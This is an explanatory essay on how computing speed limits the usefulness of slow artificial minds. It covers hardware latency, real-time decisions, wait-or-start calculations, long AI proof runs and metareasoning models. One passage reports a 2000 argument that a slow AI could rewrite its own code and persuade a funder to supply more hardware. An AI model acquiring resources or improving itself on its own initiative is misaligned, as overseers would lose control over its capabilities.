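# Slow artificial minds: how computing speed limits usefulness, real-time decisions and hardware forecasts

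## What does it mean for a machine to think slowly?

A slow artificial mind is a computer system that reaches good answers but takes longer than a person would, or longer than the situation allows. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue played chess at about the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A commenter on Ege Erdil's essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) pointed out that chess programs on ordinary computers could also match the top human players that year, but only with orders of magnitude more thinking time than those players had. The programs would have chosen good moves, but too slowly for a game with normal time limits.

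How much a delay matters depends on what the answer is for. A mathematical proof is just as useful if it arrives a few days later, but a decision to brake is not. Speed also affects forecasts of general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, because many estimates of the hardware it will need assume that it must work as fast as a human. A slower machine would need less hardware, though it might be useful for fewer things.

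### From operations to thoughts

Two numbers usually describe the speed of hardware. The clock rate is how many times a second the chip's circuits step forward. Operations per second is how many elementary calculations, such as additions and multiplications, the machine completes. Neither is the speed of the mind that runs on it. On a computer a thought is a stretch of program, and that stretch takes a certain number of operations, so:

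time for a thought = operations the thought needs ÷ operations per second the machine delivers

The top of the fraction, the number of operations needed, depends on the program. A better method reaches the same answer in fewer operations, so a mind can speed up on unchanged hardware. The bottom is the number of operations the machine actually performs per second, which is often well below the advertised figure because the arithmetic circuits sit idle while data arrives from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, considers a server that uses 15% of its arithmetic capacity while answering its users. The data sheet would overstate that server's speed by a factor of nearly seven.

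The formula also assumes that the program fits in the machine's memory. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) treated memory and speed separately when he estimated what a computer would need to pass for a person in typed conversation. He guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough, and he thought the machines of his day were probably fast enough already. Extra time does not easily make up for missing memory. A machine can repeatedly fetch the parts that do not fit from a disk, but its delivered speed then drops sharply.

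Suppose a mind needs 10^15 operations for each second of thinking at a human pace, which is the rough figure Erdil uses for the brain, and the machine running it performs 10^12 operations per second. Each second of thought then takes 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. The slowdown factor, which is the time the machine takes divided by the time a person takes for the same thing, is 1,000. The mind produces the same words it would at full speed, but a reply that a person gives after three seconds arrives after fifty minutes. Ten minutes of its conversation take 10,000 minutes, or just under a week.

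### Latency, throughput and serial speed

"Fast" can mean low latency or high throughput, among other things. If a baker's oven bakes forty loaves in an hour, its latency is one hour, the time from putting the dough in to taking the bread out. Its throughput, the amount of work it finishes per unit of time, is forty loaves an hour. Adding a second identical oven doubles the bakery's throughput, but each loaf still takes an hour.

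Serial speed is how fast one chain of dependent steps can run. Dough has to rise before it bakes, so ten bakers can make ten loaves in the time of one but cannot make one loaf in a tenth of the time. Much reasoning is also serial, since later steps use the results of earlier ones. Language models write text one token at a time, where a token is usually a little shorter than a word, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. A provider can produce many tokens per second in total by serving many users at once, but each user's answer still arrives at the serial speed. Adding chips can raise that speed only up to a point. In Erdil's model of the process, each token takes longer once the number of chips passes an optimum, regardless of budget.

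The same limit applies to the mind with a slowdown factor of 1,000. If a thousand machines each run a copy of it, they can hold a thousand conversations at once, but each conversation will still take a week. The machines can hold a single conversation at normal speed only if the thinking can be split into a thousand parts that don't have to wait for one another, and if passing results between them doesn't use up the time saved.

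### Why a fast clock does not make a fast mind

Synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other, typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second. The clock of a modern AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, which is ten million to a billion times faster. People sometimes conclude that a machine must think that many times faster than a human.

Erdil's essay rebuts this inference by adding up delays on Nvidia's A100, a graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. One tick of its clock lasts about a nanosecond. Fetching a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes some 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. The basic step of a neural network is a matrix multiplication, which combines the inputs with the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. Even a tiny one takes the A100 at least about 4.5 microseconds, or more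 than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds. A large language model performs around 200 of these in sequence, so a single pass through the model takes about 20 milliseconds and yields one token. At that rate, the model produces 50 tokens per second for any one answer, and each token takes nearly 30 million ticks.

The figure of 50 tokens a second in this calculation comes from hardware that is now old, and it isn't a fixed limit. Gwern Branwen's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025) cites 1,500 tokens a second for a mid-sized model on Cerebras chips. That is thirty times faster, but a gigahertz clock still ticks about 670,000 times for every token.

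In a brain, every synapse is its own piece of hardware, and all of them can work at once. A chip has far fewer calculating units than a large model has weights, so each unit must handle many weights in turn, which accounts for most of the missing speed. A hardware engineer commenting on Erdil's essay compared the roughly 560,000 multiplying units in an H100, the successor to the A100, with a model's 175 billion weights. Each unit must process about 310,000 weights one after another, so a clock running at 1.755 billion ticks a second allows at most a few thousand passes through the model per second. Even this estimate is too high, because the weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 commonly has 80 gigabytes of memory.

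A more cautious version of the clock argument allows a thousand clock ticks for each firing of a neuron. At a billion ticks a second, that still gives a million firings a second, 10,000 times as many as a quick neuron's hundred. But this calculation covers only one neuron. The brain has more than eighty billion others, and today's chips would have to process them in turn on the same circuits.

The engineer concluded that adding circuits until every weight had its own multiplier might make a machine run about a million times faster than the brain, but would take some 310,000 times as much silicon. Another participant doubted this, because a single chip with 10^15 multipliers would be about a kilometre across, and the time light needs to cross it would limit the clock to around 300,000 ticks a second. The engineer answered that a designer would spread the work over thousands of smaller chips,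 and they did not settle the matter. The clock comparison therefore has some value as a remark about what future hardware might allow, but it is close to useless as a guide to how fast an actual machine thinks.

Turing made the same comparison more carefully. He estimated that the parts of a computer worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he treated the difference as a "margin of safety" to cover losses of speed "arising in many ways". On the A100, these losses amount to a factor of tens of millions, the number of clock cycles it takes to produce one token.

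How much faster a machine is also depends on the task. According to a rough comparison in the discussion under Erdil's essay, a language model running at 50 tokens a second writes perhaps 20 words in the time a quick typist writes one, while computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people do. A machine can be slower or faster than a person. As Branwen remarks, no law of nature makes human thought a speed limit, and a slowdown factor below 1 describes a mind that is faster than a person's.

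### Keeping pace with the problem

A slowdown factor compares the machine's speed with that of a person or of the system it simulates. A machine runs in real time when it can keep pace with the process it simulates, observes or controls. For a simulation, this means a slowdown factor of 1 or less.

Weather forecasting was an early test of whether calculation could keep pace with events. During the First World War the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson worked out by hand how the air pressure at one point would change over six hours. According to NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, this took him six weeks, about 170 times as long as the period he was forecasting, and the result was badly wrong. Richardson reckoned that keeping pace with the weather would take 64,000 people calculating together. *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (Charney,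 Fjørtoft and von Neumann, 1950) presented four 24-hour forecasts that ENIAC, an early electronic computer, computed that year from real observations. Each took about 24 hours to compute, so the team was "just able to keep pace with the weather", as quoted on History of Information's page on the first weather forecast by electronic computer.

A computer that takes a day to simulate a day runs in exactly real time, with a ratio of computing time to simulated time of 1. That is too slow for a forecast, because the prediction for tomorrow is ready only when tomorrow is over. Forecasting needs a ratio far below 1, whereas a flight simulator can run at 1 because the pilot only needs the simulated aircraft to respond as a real one would.

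In other work, a slowdown factor far above 1 does little harm. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of a computer model of the nerve cells under one square millimetre of brain surface. The slowdown factor appears there as the "real-time factor", the time on the laboratory clock divided by the time that passes inside the model. In 2014 one simulated second took several minutes, and by 2023 the fastest system ran the model twenty times faster than real time. Early experiments took so long that the model's practical use was limited, but the delay did not make any result wrong, because the simulated tissue did not change while the computer worked out the next step.

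So the slowdown factor alone does not settle whether a machine is too slow. The rest of the subject turns on a different ratio:

time needed to compute the answer ÷ time in which the problem changes enough to spoil it

If this ratio is well below 1, the answer still fits the situation when it arrives, but if the ratio is above 1, the answer is already out of date, however good the reasoning was. The rate of change in the denominator varies enormously. In *Ultra Instinct* (2025), the roboticist Eric Jang arranges decisions along a frequency spectrum, with examples such as which projects to pursue at work, what to have for lunch and whether to swerve the car. At the slow end, Jang puts things that hardly look like decisions, such as the way a balsa tree puts all its growth into height until it is taller than its neighbours and only then spreads its leaves.

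The mind with a slowdown factor of 1,000 can make some of these decisions in time but not others. If a person needs an hour to choose a project, the machine needs six weeks, which is tolerable if the options stay open for half a year. A choice about lunch that takes a person a minute takes the machine almost 17 hours, by which time lunch is over. A decision to swerve that takes a person half a second takes the machine more than eight minutes, which is too late to avoid a collision.

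### Tasks that wait, tasks with deadlines, tasks that keep changing

Some tasks, such as solving a crossword or proving a mathematical conjecture, do not change while someone works on them. The denominator of the ratio is then practically infinite, and the only drawbacks of delay are the wait and the electricity used.

Other tasks have a deadline after which an answer loses most or all of its value, even if the problem itself does not change. A sealed bid for a house may be well judged, but nobody will open it if it arrives an hour after the closing time. In 2024, two systems from Google DeepMind (2024) attempted the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scored 28 points out of 42, the top of the silver-medal range. The students had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three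 days on others. The systems earned full marks for every problem they solved, but a proof that took three days would have earned nothing under the contest's time limit. A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 35 points, a gold-medal score, from a version of its Gemini model that worked within that limit.

The Olympiad shows that the same problem may or may not have a time limit, depending on the circumstances. A mathematician can work slowly on a proof until a rival is about to publish. A chess position doesn't change while a player thinks, but in a tournament the player's clock keeps running, so slow play uses up time that the player will want later in the game.

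Driving is one of the tasks that change continuously, so it has no single deadline for an answer. Until a car receives a new instruction, it carries on with the old one. At 30 metres per second, a fast motorway speed, a latency of one second means that the car has travelled 30 metres since the image it is acting on was captured. High throughput does not remove this delay. A system could issue fifty perfectly computed steering commands every second, but if each were based on a view of the road one second old, the car would still be responding to where a pedestrian was a second earlier.

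## What use is a mind that runs a thousand or a million times slower than a person?

On 4 April 2000, three subscribers to the Extropians mailing list, an internet forum for enthusiasts of artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and life extension, argued about whether a very slow artificial mind would be useful. Mike Linksvayer (2000) described a symposium on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Someone there had asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec whether the computers of 2000 could run the machine intelligence that people might know how to create a century later. Both seemed to say no, because those computers had too little storage and speed. Linksvayer accepted the point about storage, but asked why an intelligent program on "glacially slow hardware" couldn't "just be really slow".

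Billy Brown (2000) argued that a human-level AI running 10^6 times slower than a person was possible in theory but would be useless. Brown didn't explain the figure, but it fits an assumption in the same message that a human-equivalent system needs about 10^15 operations a second to run in real time. A machine a million times slower would perform 10^9 operations a second, roughly the speed of a good desktop computer in 2000.

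Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), writing about AI that improves itself, answered this question with "A great deal of good". He argued that the program could rewrite its own source code, however slowly, and that its conscious thoughts could supplement mostly automatic processes. It would run faster on next year's hardware, or it could persuade IBM or another funder to pay for more hardware this year. Its makers would know that they had solved the problem of intelligence. They could also write the seed of a "Sysop" (Yudkowsky's name for a future superintelligence that would keep people from harming one another) and give it on a CD to the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, to run on the first nanocomputer.

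Three hours later Brown conceded that a machine one or two orders of magnitude too slow could be useful, but not one six orders too slow. At that speed, a ten-minute conversation would take almost 20 years, and finding out whether the AI was human-equivalent would take decades. Even for a research tool, Brown put the limit of usefulness at two to three orders of magnitude, or 100 to 1,000 times too slow. Beyond that, Brown thought researchers should work on something more tractable and wait for faster hardware.

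### Having the program and running it

Much of Yudkowsky's list concerns the value of having the program rather than running it slowly. The CD for Drexler, for example, could sit in a drawer until the nanocomputer existed. Brown's objection doesn't apply to this use, because the hardware improves whether or not the program is running.

Next year's hardware would not help much by itself. If speed doubles every two years, one year brings a factor of 1.4, and a factor of a million takes about 20 doublings, or 40 years. More money could close the gap sooner. Brown mentioned an experimental machine of 10^15 operations a second, then under construction for roughly $100 million, and expected million-dollar systems to reach that speed in a decade or so. On those numbers, the factor of a million was mostly a matter of budget, and a convinced funder could have closed the gap if the program split into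 enough parallel parts to use the whole machine.

But a funder would want a demonstration, and Brown's objection is strong here. At a slowdown factor of a million, a puzzle that takes a person one minute takes 1.9 years, and a one-hour exam takes 114 years. A hundred machines running in parallel could solve a hundred one-minute puzzles in about two years. Their answers would be some evidence of intelligence, but little evidence of whether the program can learn a trade or sustain an argument. At a factor of 1,000, the one-hour exam takes six weeks, which is a short wait for such an important result.

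It is also unclear how the owner of a slow machine would get the program. At the symposium John Koza, who bred programs by simulated evolution, estimated that evolving a program for something like one second of brain activity would take 10^15 operations, or months on an ordinary PC. Linksvayer thought this was irrelevant, since a program that has learned a skill once can be copied without limit. Brown replied that running the finished mind would already take 10^15 operations a second, and that evolving it would probably take years on a machine 100 to 10,000 times larger. If that is right, anyone with enough hardware to evolve the mind could already run it at full speed. A program written by hand would avoid this problem, as would the one in the symposium question, which assumes that the knowledge is already there.

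A slow mind would take too long to speed itself up by rewriting its own code, because the first rewrite would run at its original speed. Suppose each rewrite needs one day of thought at a human pace and doubles the program's speed. At a factor of a million, the first rewrite takes about 2,700 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, for a total of some 5,500 years. At a factor of 1,000, the whole series takes five and a half years, and the first rewrite still takes half of that. Human programmers working on the same code at human speed would usually find the improvements first, unless the slow mind could see some that they could not.

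AI agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents at the AI company OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. Those agents are not slow, but a mind with the same 75% failure rate and a slowdown factor of 1,000 would spend more than five months on each attempt at a four-hour task. If its attempts were independent, it would need four on average to succeed once, which would take nearly two years.

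A more modest use is occasional advice to a faster, automatic system. A mind slowed by a factor of 1,000 gets through almost nine hours of thought in a year. A company could make some use of nine hours a year from a good adviser if its questions could wait. A mind slowed by a factor of a million would get through about half a minute of thought in the same time.

### Start now or wait for a faster machine?

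Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues had calculated the exact benefit of waiting, as Brown advised, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (December 1999). They interpreted Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months of the computing power available at a given price. At that rate, a researcher with a fixed budget and a long enough calculation could wait two years, buy a better computer and still finish no later than a colleague who had started at once.

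Let N be the time the job would take on today's machine, D the doubling time and s the time spent waiting. After the wait the new machine is 2^(s/D) times as fast, so the job finishes at

finish = s + N × 2^(−s/D)

Waiting one more day costs a day. It also shortens the run, by a fraction (ln 2)/D of its length for each unit of time waited, where ln 2 is about 0.69. The saving exceeds the cost as long as the run would take longer than D/ln 2. So the rule is to wait while the job exceeds the doubling time divided by ln 2, and to start once it has shrunk to that length. The best wait is therefore

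s = (D/ln 2) × ln(N ÷ (D/ln 2))

If computing speed doubles every 18 months, a job that would take more than 26 months on current hardware will finish sooner if the researcher waits and runs it on a faster machine. Gottbrath and colleagues gave the example of a job that would take 41.2 months. After a year's wait it takes 26 months, so the researcher finishes about three months earlier than by starting at once.

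Brown's conversation, at a factor of a million, is a job of 19 years. If speed doubles every two years, the threshold is 2.9 years. The best plan is to wait about 5.4 years, buy a machine and finish after 8.3, less than half the time an immediate start would take. The same rule gives the largest job worth starting at once for any slowdown factor:

| Slowdown factor | Time for a ten-minute conversation | Largest job worth starting now, in human thinking time |
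|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 hours | 253 hours |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 25 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 weeks | 2.5 hours |
| 100,000 | 1.9 years | 15 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 19 years | 91 seconds |

For a ten-minute conversation, waiting becomes worthwhile only at a slowdown factor of about 150,000, far above Brown's limit of 100 to 1,000. That limit fits jobs that would take a person 25 to 250 hours, or roughly three days to six weeks of work. Brown was talking about a research tool and may have had jobs of about this length in mind, but the slowdown at which a mind stops being useful depends on the length of the job.

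The calculation assumes that the run must finish on the machine where it began. A program can usually avoid this, because its state is data: the operator saves it, copies it to a newer machine and carries on. Suppose the conversation always runs on the fastest machine available. After T years it has done

(D/ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

years' worth of work, measured at today's speed. Setting this equal to 19 gives a finish after about 5.8 years, two and a half years sooner than the best plan with a single machine. Moving only once every two years, the run finishes after 6.6 years. When moving is free, starting at once always gives the earliest finish, since no work is lost.

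Brown's instinct is still partly right. Most of the work gets done late, on the fast machines, so someone who waited two years before starting to move from machine to machine would finish only about four months later and would avoid paying for two years of computing. Moving also requires renting hardware or buying it repeatedly, whereas Gottbrath and colleagues assumed a single purchase. And if an answer loses value with every year of delay, even the earliest finish may not be worth the cost.

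Waiting also assumes that the trend will continue. *Simulations* (2012), an article on the pitfalls of computer modelling, set out the same argument with the same growth rate, but warned that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If growth stops, someone who waited has lost time they could have spent on the work. Faster growth strengthens the case for waiting. Better programs can speed up the mind just as better chips can, and if the two together halve the doubling time, the threshold for waiting halves too.

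### Machine work that took days

Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof took three days to produce its olympiad proofs in 2024, at least 16 times as long as a student could have spent on them. That slowdown is in the range where Brown had conceded the point. The proofs were correct and arrived a year before the faster model of 2025, so nobody would have gained by waiting for it.

Since then, AI systems have worked for several days at a time on problems that people had not solved. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed some seventeen years before. It concerns polynomials whose variables are bits and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The theorem is that every such polynomial has a bit that, when flipped, changes the value on average by at least an amount that depends on the polynomial's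 degree and how much its value varies, but not on the number of bits. It follows that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic, produced a complete proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. PSI then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the original result twice.

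The three days didn't matter, since the conjecture did not change during the run. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he did not yet understand the proof, but believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. In 2019 he had blogged about an earlier attempt that turned out to be wrong.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a longer run, finished by early September, in which its model Claude translated a proof of the theorem into Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who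 had £1 million and five years for a project on the same theorem, compiled the code and confirmed that the proof is correct. He wrote in *FLT* (2026), on the Xena blog, that compiling it on a 96-core machine took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's whole mathematics library.

If Buzzard had wanted only a checked proof, this would be a clear case for slacking, since he could have waited two years and let a better machine do the job in 11 days. But he had also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Lean's library and to write a document that would let people explore the modern proof. The 13 million lines do neither, and they follow an older version of the argument. In Buzzard's view, we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from them, since number theorists were already sure of the theorem. The run was useful as evidence of how much existing mathematics machines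 can now check.

### Checking the answer and talking to the machine

The usefulness of an 11-day run depends on how well its result is tested. *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, by the software trainer Gorman (2026), argues that people who boast of agents writing complex software unattended for hours or days have often failed to notice that the software is broken. Gorman bases this on mutation testing, in which a programmer plants small errors in the code to see whether its tests catch them, and often finds that they don't. Gorman considers reliable unattended programming over such periods highly improbable.

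The Fermat run was a huge unattended programming project, and it succeeded. Lean rejects any step that does not follow, so an agent cannot build on a faulty theorem for a week without finding out, whereas ordinary software rarely has so complete a test. Such a test matters even more for a slow mind, because an error found only at the end may mean repeating the whole run. With a slowdown factor of 1,000, repeating one day's thought takes 2.7 years.

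Even when Lean confirms that code proves a formal statement, a person must check that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. Whether it does was one of four questions Buzzard posted in November 2026, eight days before the Lean community certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The other three, listed in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), were whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's core. The community ran the corresponding checks within a day of the proof's release, even though the code was about 17 million lines long.

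The Riemann proof also shows why a slow mind may need more than a stable question and a checkable answer to be useful. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof through months of repeated, guided work with Claude, whereas OpenAI had obtained most of its mathematical results of October 2026 from a single prompt each. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account in which Alpöge steered the search towards the right setting and Claude pulled ahead only near the end. If such a collaboration needs a hundred replies and each takes the model ten minutes, the replies take less than a day in all. With a slowdown factor of 1,000, they take almost two years, during which the mathematician mostly waits. A slow mind is therefore best suited to questions it can answer without guidance along the way.

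Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to carry over to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. That last use is close to the first item on the April 2000 list. It is easy to test whether a rewritten program runs faster, but each test of a very slow program takes a long time.

### A long run is not a slow mind

None of these systems was a thousand times slower than a person. The Fermat run took 11 days because the job was enormous. 量子位's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, a Chinese press report, puts the run's output at about 6 billion tokens, or some 6,300 a second, from dozens of agents working in parallel. A single agent writing 50 tokens a second would have needed nearly four years. Compared with Buzzard's five-year project, the run's slowdown factor was below one hundredth, though the comparison is loose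 because the two projects had different aims.

In the same 11 days, a mind running 1,000 times slower than a person does as much thinking as a person does in 16 minutes, and one running a million times slower does less than a second's worth. The Fermat run is evidence that a long wait can be acceptable for a valuable task, but it doesn't show that a slow mind could have done the task in any reasonable time.

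If the Fermat system had run a thousand times slower, the job would have taken 30 years. If computer speed doubled every two years and the run couldn't be moved to a new machine, the fastest plan would be to wait 6.8 years before starting and finish after 9.7 years in total. If the run could move to each new machine, starting immediately would finish it in seven years. Work of this kind should be easy to move. According to 量子位, the agents on the Fermat project lost track of one another's progress at first, and recovered when the team gave them a shared map of which theorems they had proved and which still lacked a prerequisite. A faster machine could continue from the same map and files. For the actual 11-day run, waiting would have finished the job sooner only if computers were doubling in speed about once a week.

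## How long should an agent think while its problem is changing?

An agent whose problem is changing has to choose when to stop thinking. More thought usually improves its decision, but the longer it thinks, the more likely it is that its assumptions will no longer be true when it finishes. A machine trying to prove a conjecture can keep working until it has a proof, because the conjecture doesn't change. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out that standard decision theory leaves out the choice of when to stop. In that theory, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), as though the calculation took no time.

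### Answers that improve with time

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, considered a robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals. The robot must classify each object after it comes into view and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an object's image, the more likely it is to be right. But the time it has for each object varies, because the belt can speed up and several objects can arrive close together.

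A program that needs a fixed time to produce any answer wastes the spare seconds when the belt is slow and has no answer ready when the belt is fast. Schut and Wooldridge (2001) give a medical example in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to identify an infection, the early expert system MYCIN could not reach a decision any sooner. A physician often has to decide earlier, on the first signs of bacterial growth.

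Dean and Boddy's solution was the anytime algorithm, a procedure that can be stopped at any time and gives better answers the longer it runs. The agent can also pause and resume it with almost no overhead. For example, some route planners start with any tour of the addresses and keep replacing parts of it with shorter ones, so the driver has a complete route whenever it is time to leave.

The performance profile of an anytime algorithm is the expected quality of its answer as a function of running time. A programmer can estimate it by running the algorithm on many sample problems. Many profiles show diminishing returns, meaning that each extra second improves the answer no more than the one before. A courier who cares only about finishing early can use such a profile to decide when to stop planning, which is once another second of planning would shorten the trip by a second or less.

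### Dividing time between decisions

With several objects on the belt, the robot must also decide which one to think about. Under Dean and Boddy's rule, it spends the next slice of time on the decision that gains most from it. The robot applies the rule backwards from the last deadline, because an early decision can use only the time before its own deadline.

Suppose that object A reaches the end of the belt in four seconds and object B in six. Each second of analysis adds this many percentage points to the chance of classifying the object correctly:

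| Object | 1st second | 2nd second | 3rd second | 4th second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 8 | 4 |

Only B can use the last two seconds, since A has gone by then, and B gains 45 points from them. The robot then divides up the four seconds before A's deadline. The first three seconds spent on A add 40, 20 and 10 points, each more than the 8 points from a third second on B. A fourth second on A would add only 5 points, so the robot spends the remaining second on B. Each object receives three seconds, for a total of 123 points. A robot that planned from the start and always took the largest immediate gain would score 117, because it would spend two of the four seconds before A's deadline on B, which could have waited.

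If more thinking brings diminishing returns, the backward rule can divide thinking time as close to optimally as desired, given short enough slices. The rule assumes that more thought never makes an answer worse, but Dean and Boddy noted that this fails when observations go stale. A robot that takes its sensor reading later has fresher data but less time to think about them. Dean and Boddy proposed treating the value of a decision as a function of both the thinking time and the gap between reading and event, so that the schedule also determines when to take the reading.

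### The value of one more computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated thinking as a series of separate steps, each of which has to earn its delay. In their theory a computation is an action like any other:

net value of a computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the delay

The agent runs the computation with the highest net value, then re-evaluates the remaining ones. When no computation has a positive net value, it acts.

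Schut and Wooldridge give the example of a chief executive who is inclined to cut spending but could first run a simulation that takes a week. If the simulation leads the executive to close factories instead, its value is that of closing factories in a week minus that of cutting spending today. A simulation that cannot change the decision has negative value, however much the executive would learn from it, because it only delays the cuts.

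To test the idea, Russell and Wefald wrote a program for the board game Othello, described in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989). It soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method for such games, while examining significantly fewer positions. A refined version did better still, winning six of eight games against an alpha-beta program that searched six moves deep. It examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million, according to Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990). Eight games are a small sample. The position counts also leave out the time the program spent choosing which positions to examine, though a sixtyfold difference leaves a lot of room for that overhead.

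The Othello programs evaluated each computation as if the agent would act immediately after it. Russell and Wefald showed that this assumption does not hold in general. Suppose each step of analysis loses one point to delay, and five steps reveal a move worth 20 points more, but fewer than five reveal nothing better. A program that looks only one step ahead calculates a loss of one point and no gain, so it stops immediately and misses a net gain of 15 points.

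*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the full definition, which avoids this mistake. The value of a computation is the improvement from performing it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus a penalty for the whole sequence of computations. To calculate this value, an agent would need to know how all its later thinking might go. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) judged the optimal general solution impractical and used approximations that still looked only one cycle of thought ahead, so they could underestimate the value of thinking.

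### An illustrative model of when to stop

A simple model, meant as an illustration and not as a description of any real system, shows how the best thinking time depends on the speed of the mind and of the world. Let the quality of the answer after t seconds of thought be

quality = 1 − exp(−t/T)

where T measures how slowly the mind works. After T seconds the answer has reached 63% of its full quality, and after 3T seconds 95%. Meanwhile the opportunity to use the answer may vanish at any moment, at a constant rate of L per second. It lasts 1/L seconds on average and survives for t seconds with probability exp(−Lt). An answer that comes after the opportunity has gone is worth nothing, so the expected value of stopping at time t is

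V(t) = (1 − exp(−t/T)) × exp(−Lt)

It pays to continue as long as the quality grows by a larger percentage per second than the chance of survival falls. Setting the two rates equal gives the best stopping time:

t* = T ln(1 + 1/(LT))

With T = 10 seconds and an opportunity that lasts 100 seconds on average, the agent loses 1% of its chance every second. After 10 seconds of thought, the quality is still growing by 5.8% a second, so the agent should keep thinking. Growth falls to 1% a second after about 24 seconds, and an agent that stops then can expect a value of 0.72. The table gives the results for other opportunities.

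| Average life of the opportunity | LT | Best thinking time when T = 10 s | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 s | 0.01 | 46 s | 0.95 |
| 100 s | 0.1 | 24 s | 0.72 |
| 10 s | 1 | 6.9 s | 0.25 |
| 1 s | 10 | 0.95 s | 0.035 |
| 0.1 s | 100 | 0.1 s | 0.0037 |

Putting the best stopping time back into V(t) gives the best achievable value:

V* = (1/(1 + LT)) × (LT/(1 + LT))^(LT)

This depends only on the product LT, which is the time the mind needs divided by the time the opportunity lasts. Making the machine ten times faster therefore helps exactly as much as making the opportunity last ten times longer. For the one-second opportunity, a tenfold speed-up raises the value from 0.035 to 0.25, and another raises it to 0.72. A third adds much less, because by then the answer is nearly always good and in time. At the bottom of the table, value is roughly proportional to speed, but a mind that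 is a hundred times too slow still achieves very little after becoming ten times faster.

Suppose T is 10 seconds for a person and so 10,000 seconds for a mind with a slowdown factor of 1,000. If opportunities last 100 seconds on average, the slow mind's expected value is 0.0037, about half a percent of the person's. To do as well as the person, the slow mind needs opportunities that last nearly 28 hours on average, and it should then think for 6.7 hours.

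An agent that misjudges how fast the world is changing can lose almost all of its payoff. If it thinks for 24 seconds about an opportunity that lasts one second on average, its chance of acting in time is about one in 26 billion. Thinking too briefly does less harm but can still lose most of the payoff. An agent that stops after 0.95 seconds when the opportunity lasts 100 seconds on average gets a payoff of 0.09 instead of 0.72.

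The model also assumes that the opportunity vanishes without warning. If the agent knows it has exactly one second, it can think for the full second and expect a value of 0.095, nearly three times what it could expect if the opportunity lasted a random time averaging one second. Knowing the deadline can therefore help a slow agent as much as running on a considerably faster machine.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

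In the model, the agent thinks once and then acts. Most tasks take many actions, so an agent also has to decide how often to stop and think again. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff studied this using the Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built for testing agents. In the original Tileworld, an agent pushes tiles into holes that appear and disappear. Kinny and Georgeff removed the tiles, so their agent scored by reaching a hole before it disappeared.

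They varied the rate of world change, which is the number of steps the world's clock advances for each step of the agent's, and the planning time, which is how long the agent takes to make a plan. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the total score available. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before thinking again, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step.

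Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly and planning took long, because the cautious ones kept replanning when nothing relevant had happened. Cautious agents did better when the world changed fast and planning was quick, because a bold agent would continue towards a hole that had already disappeared or walk past a new one close by. All the agents became less effective as the world sped up.

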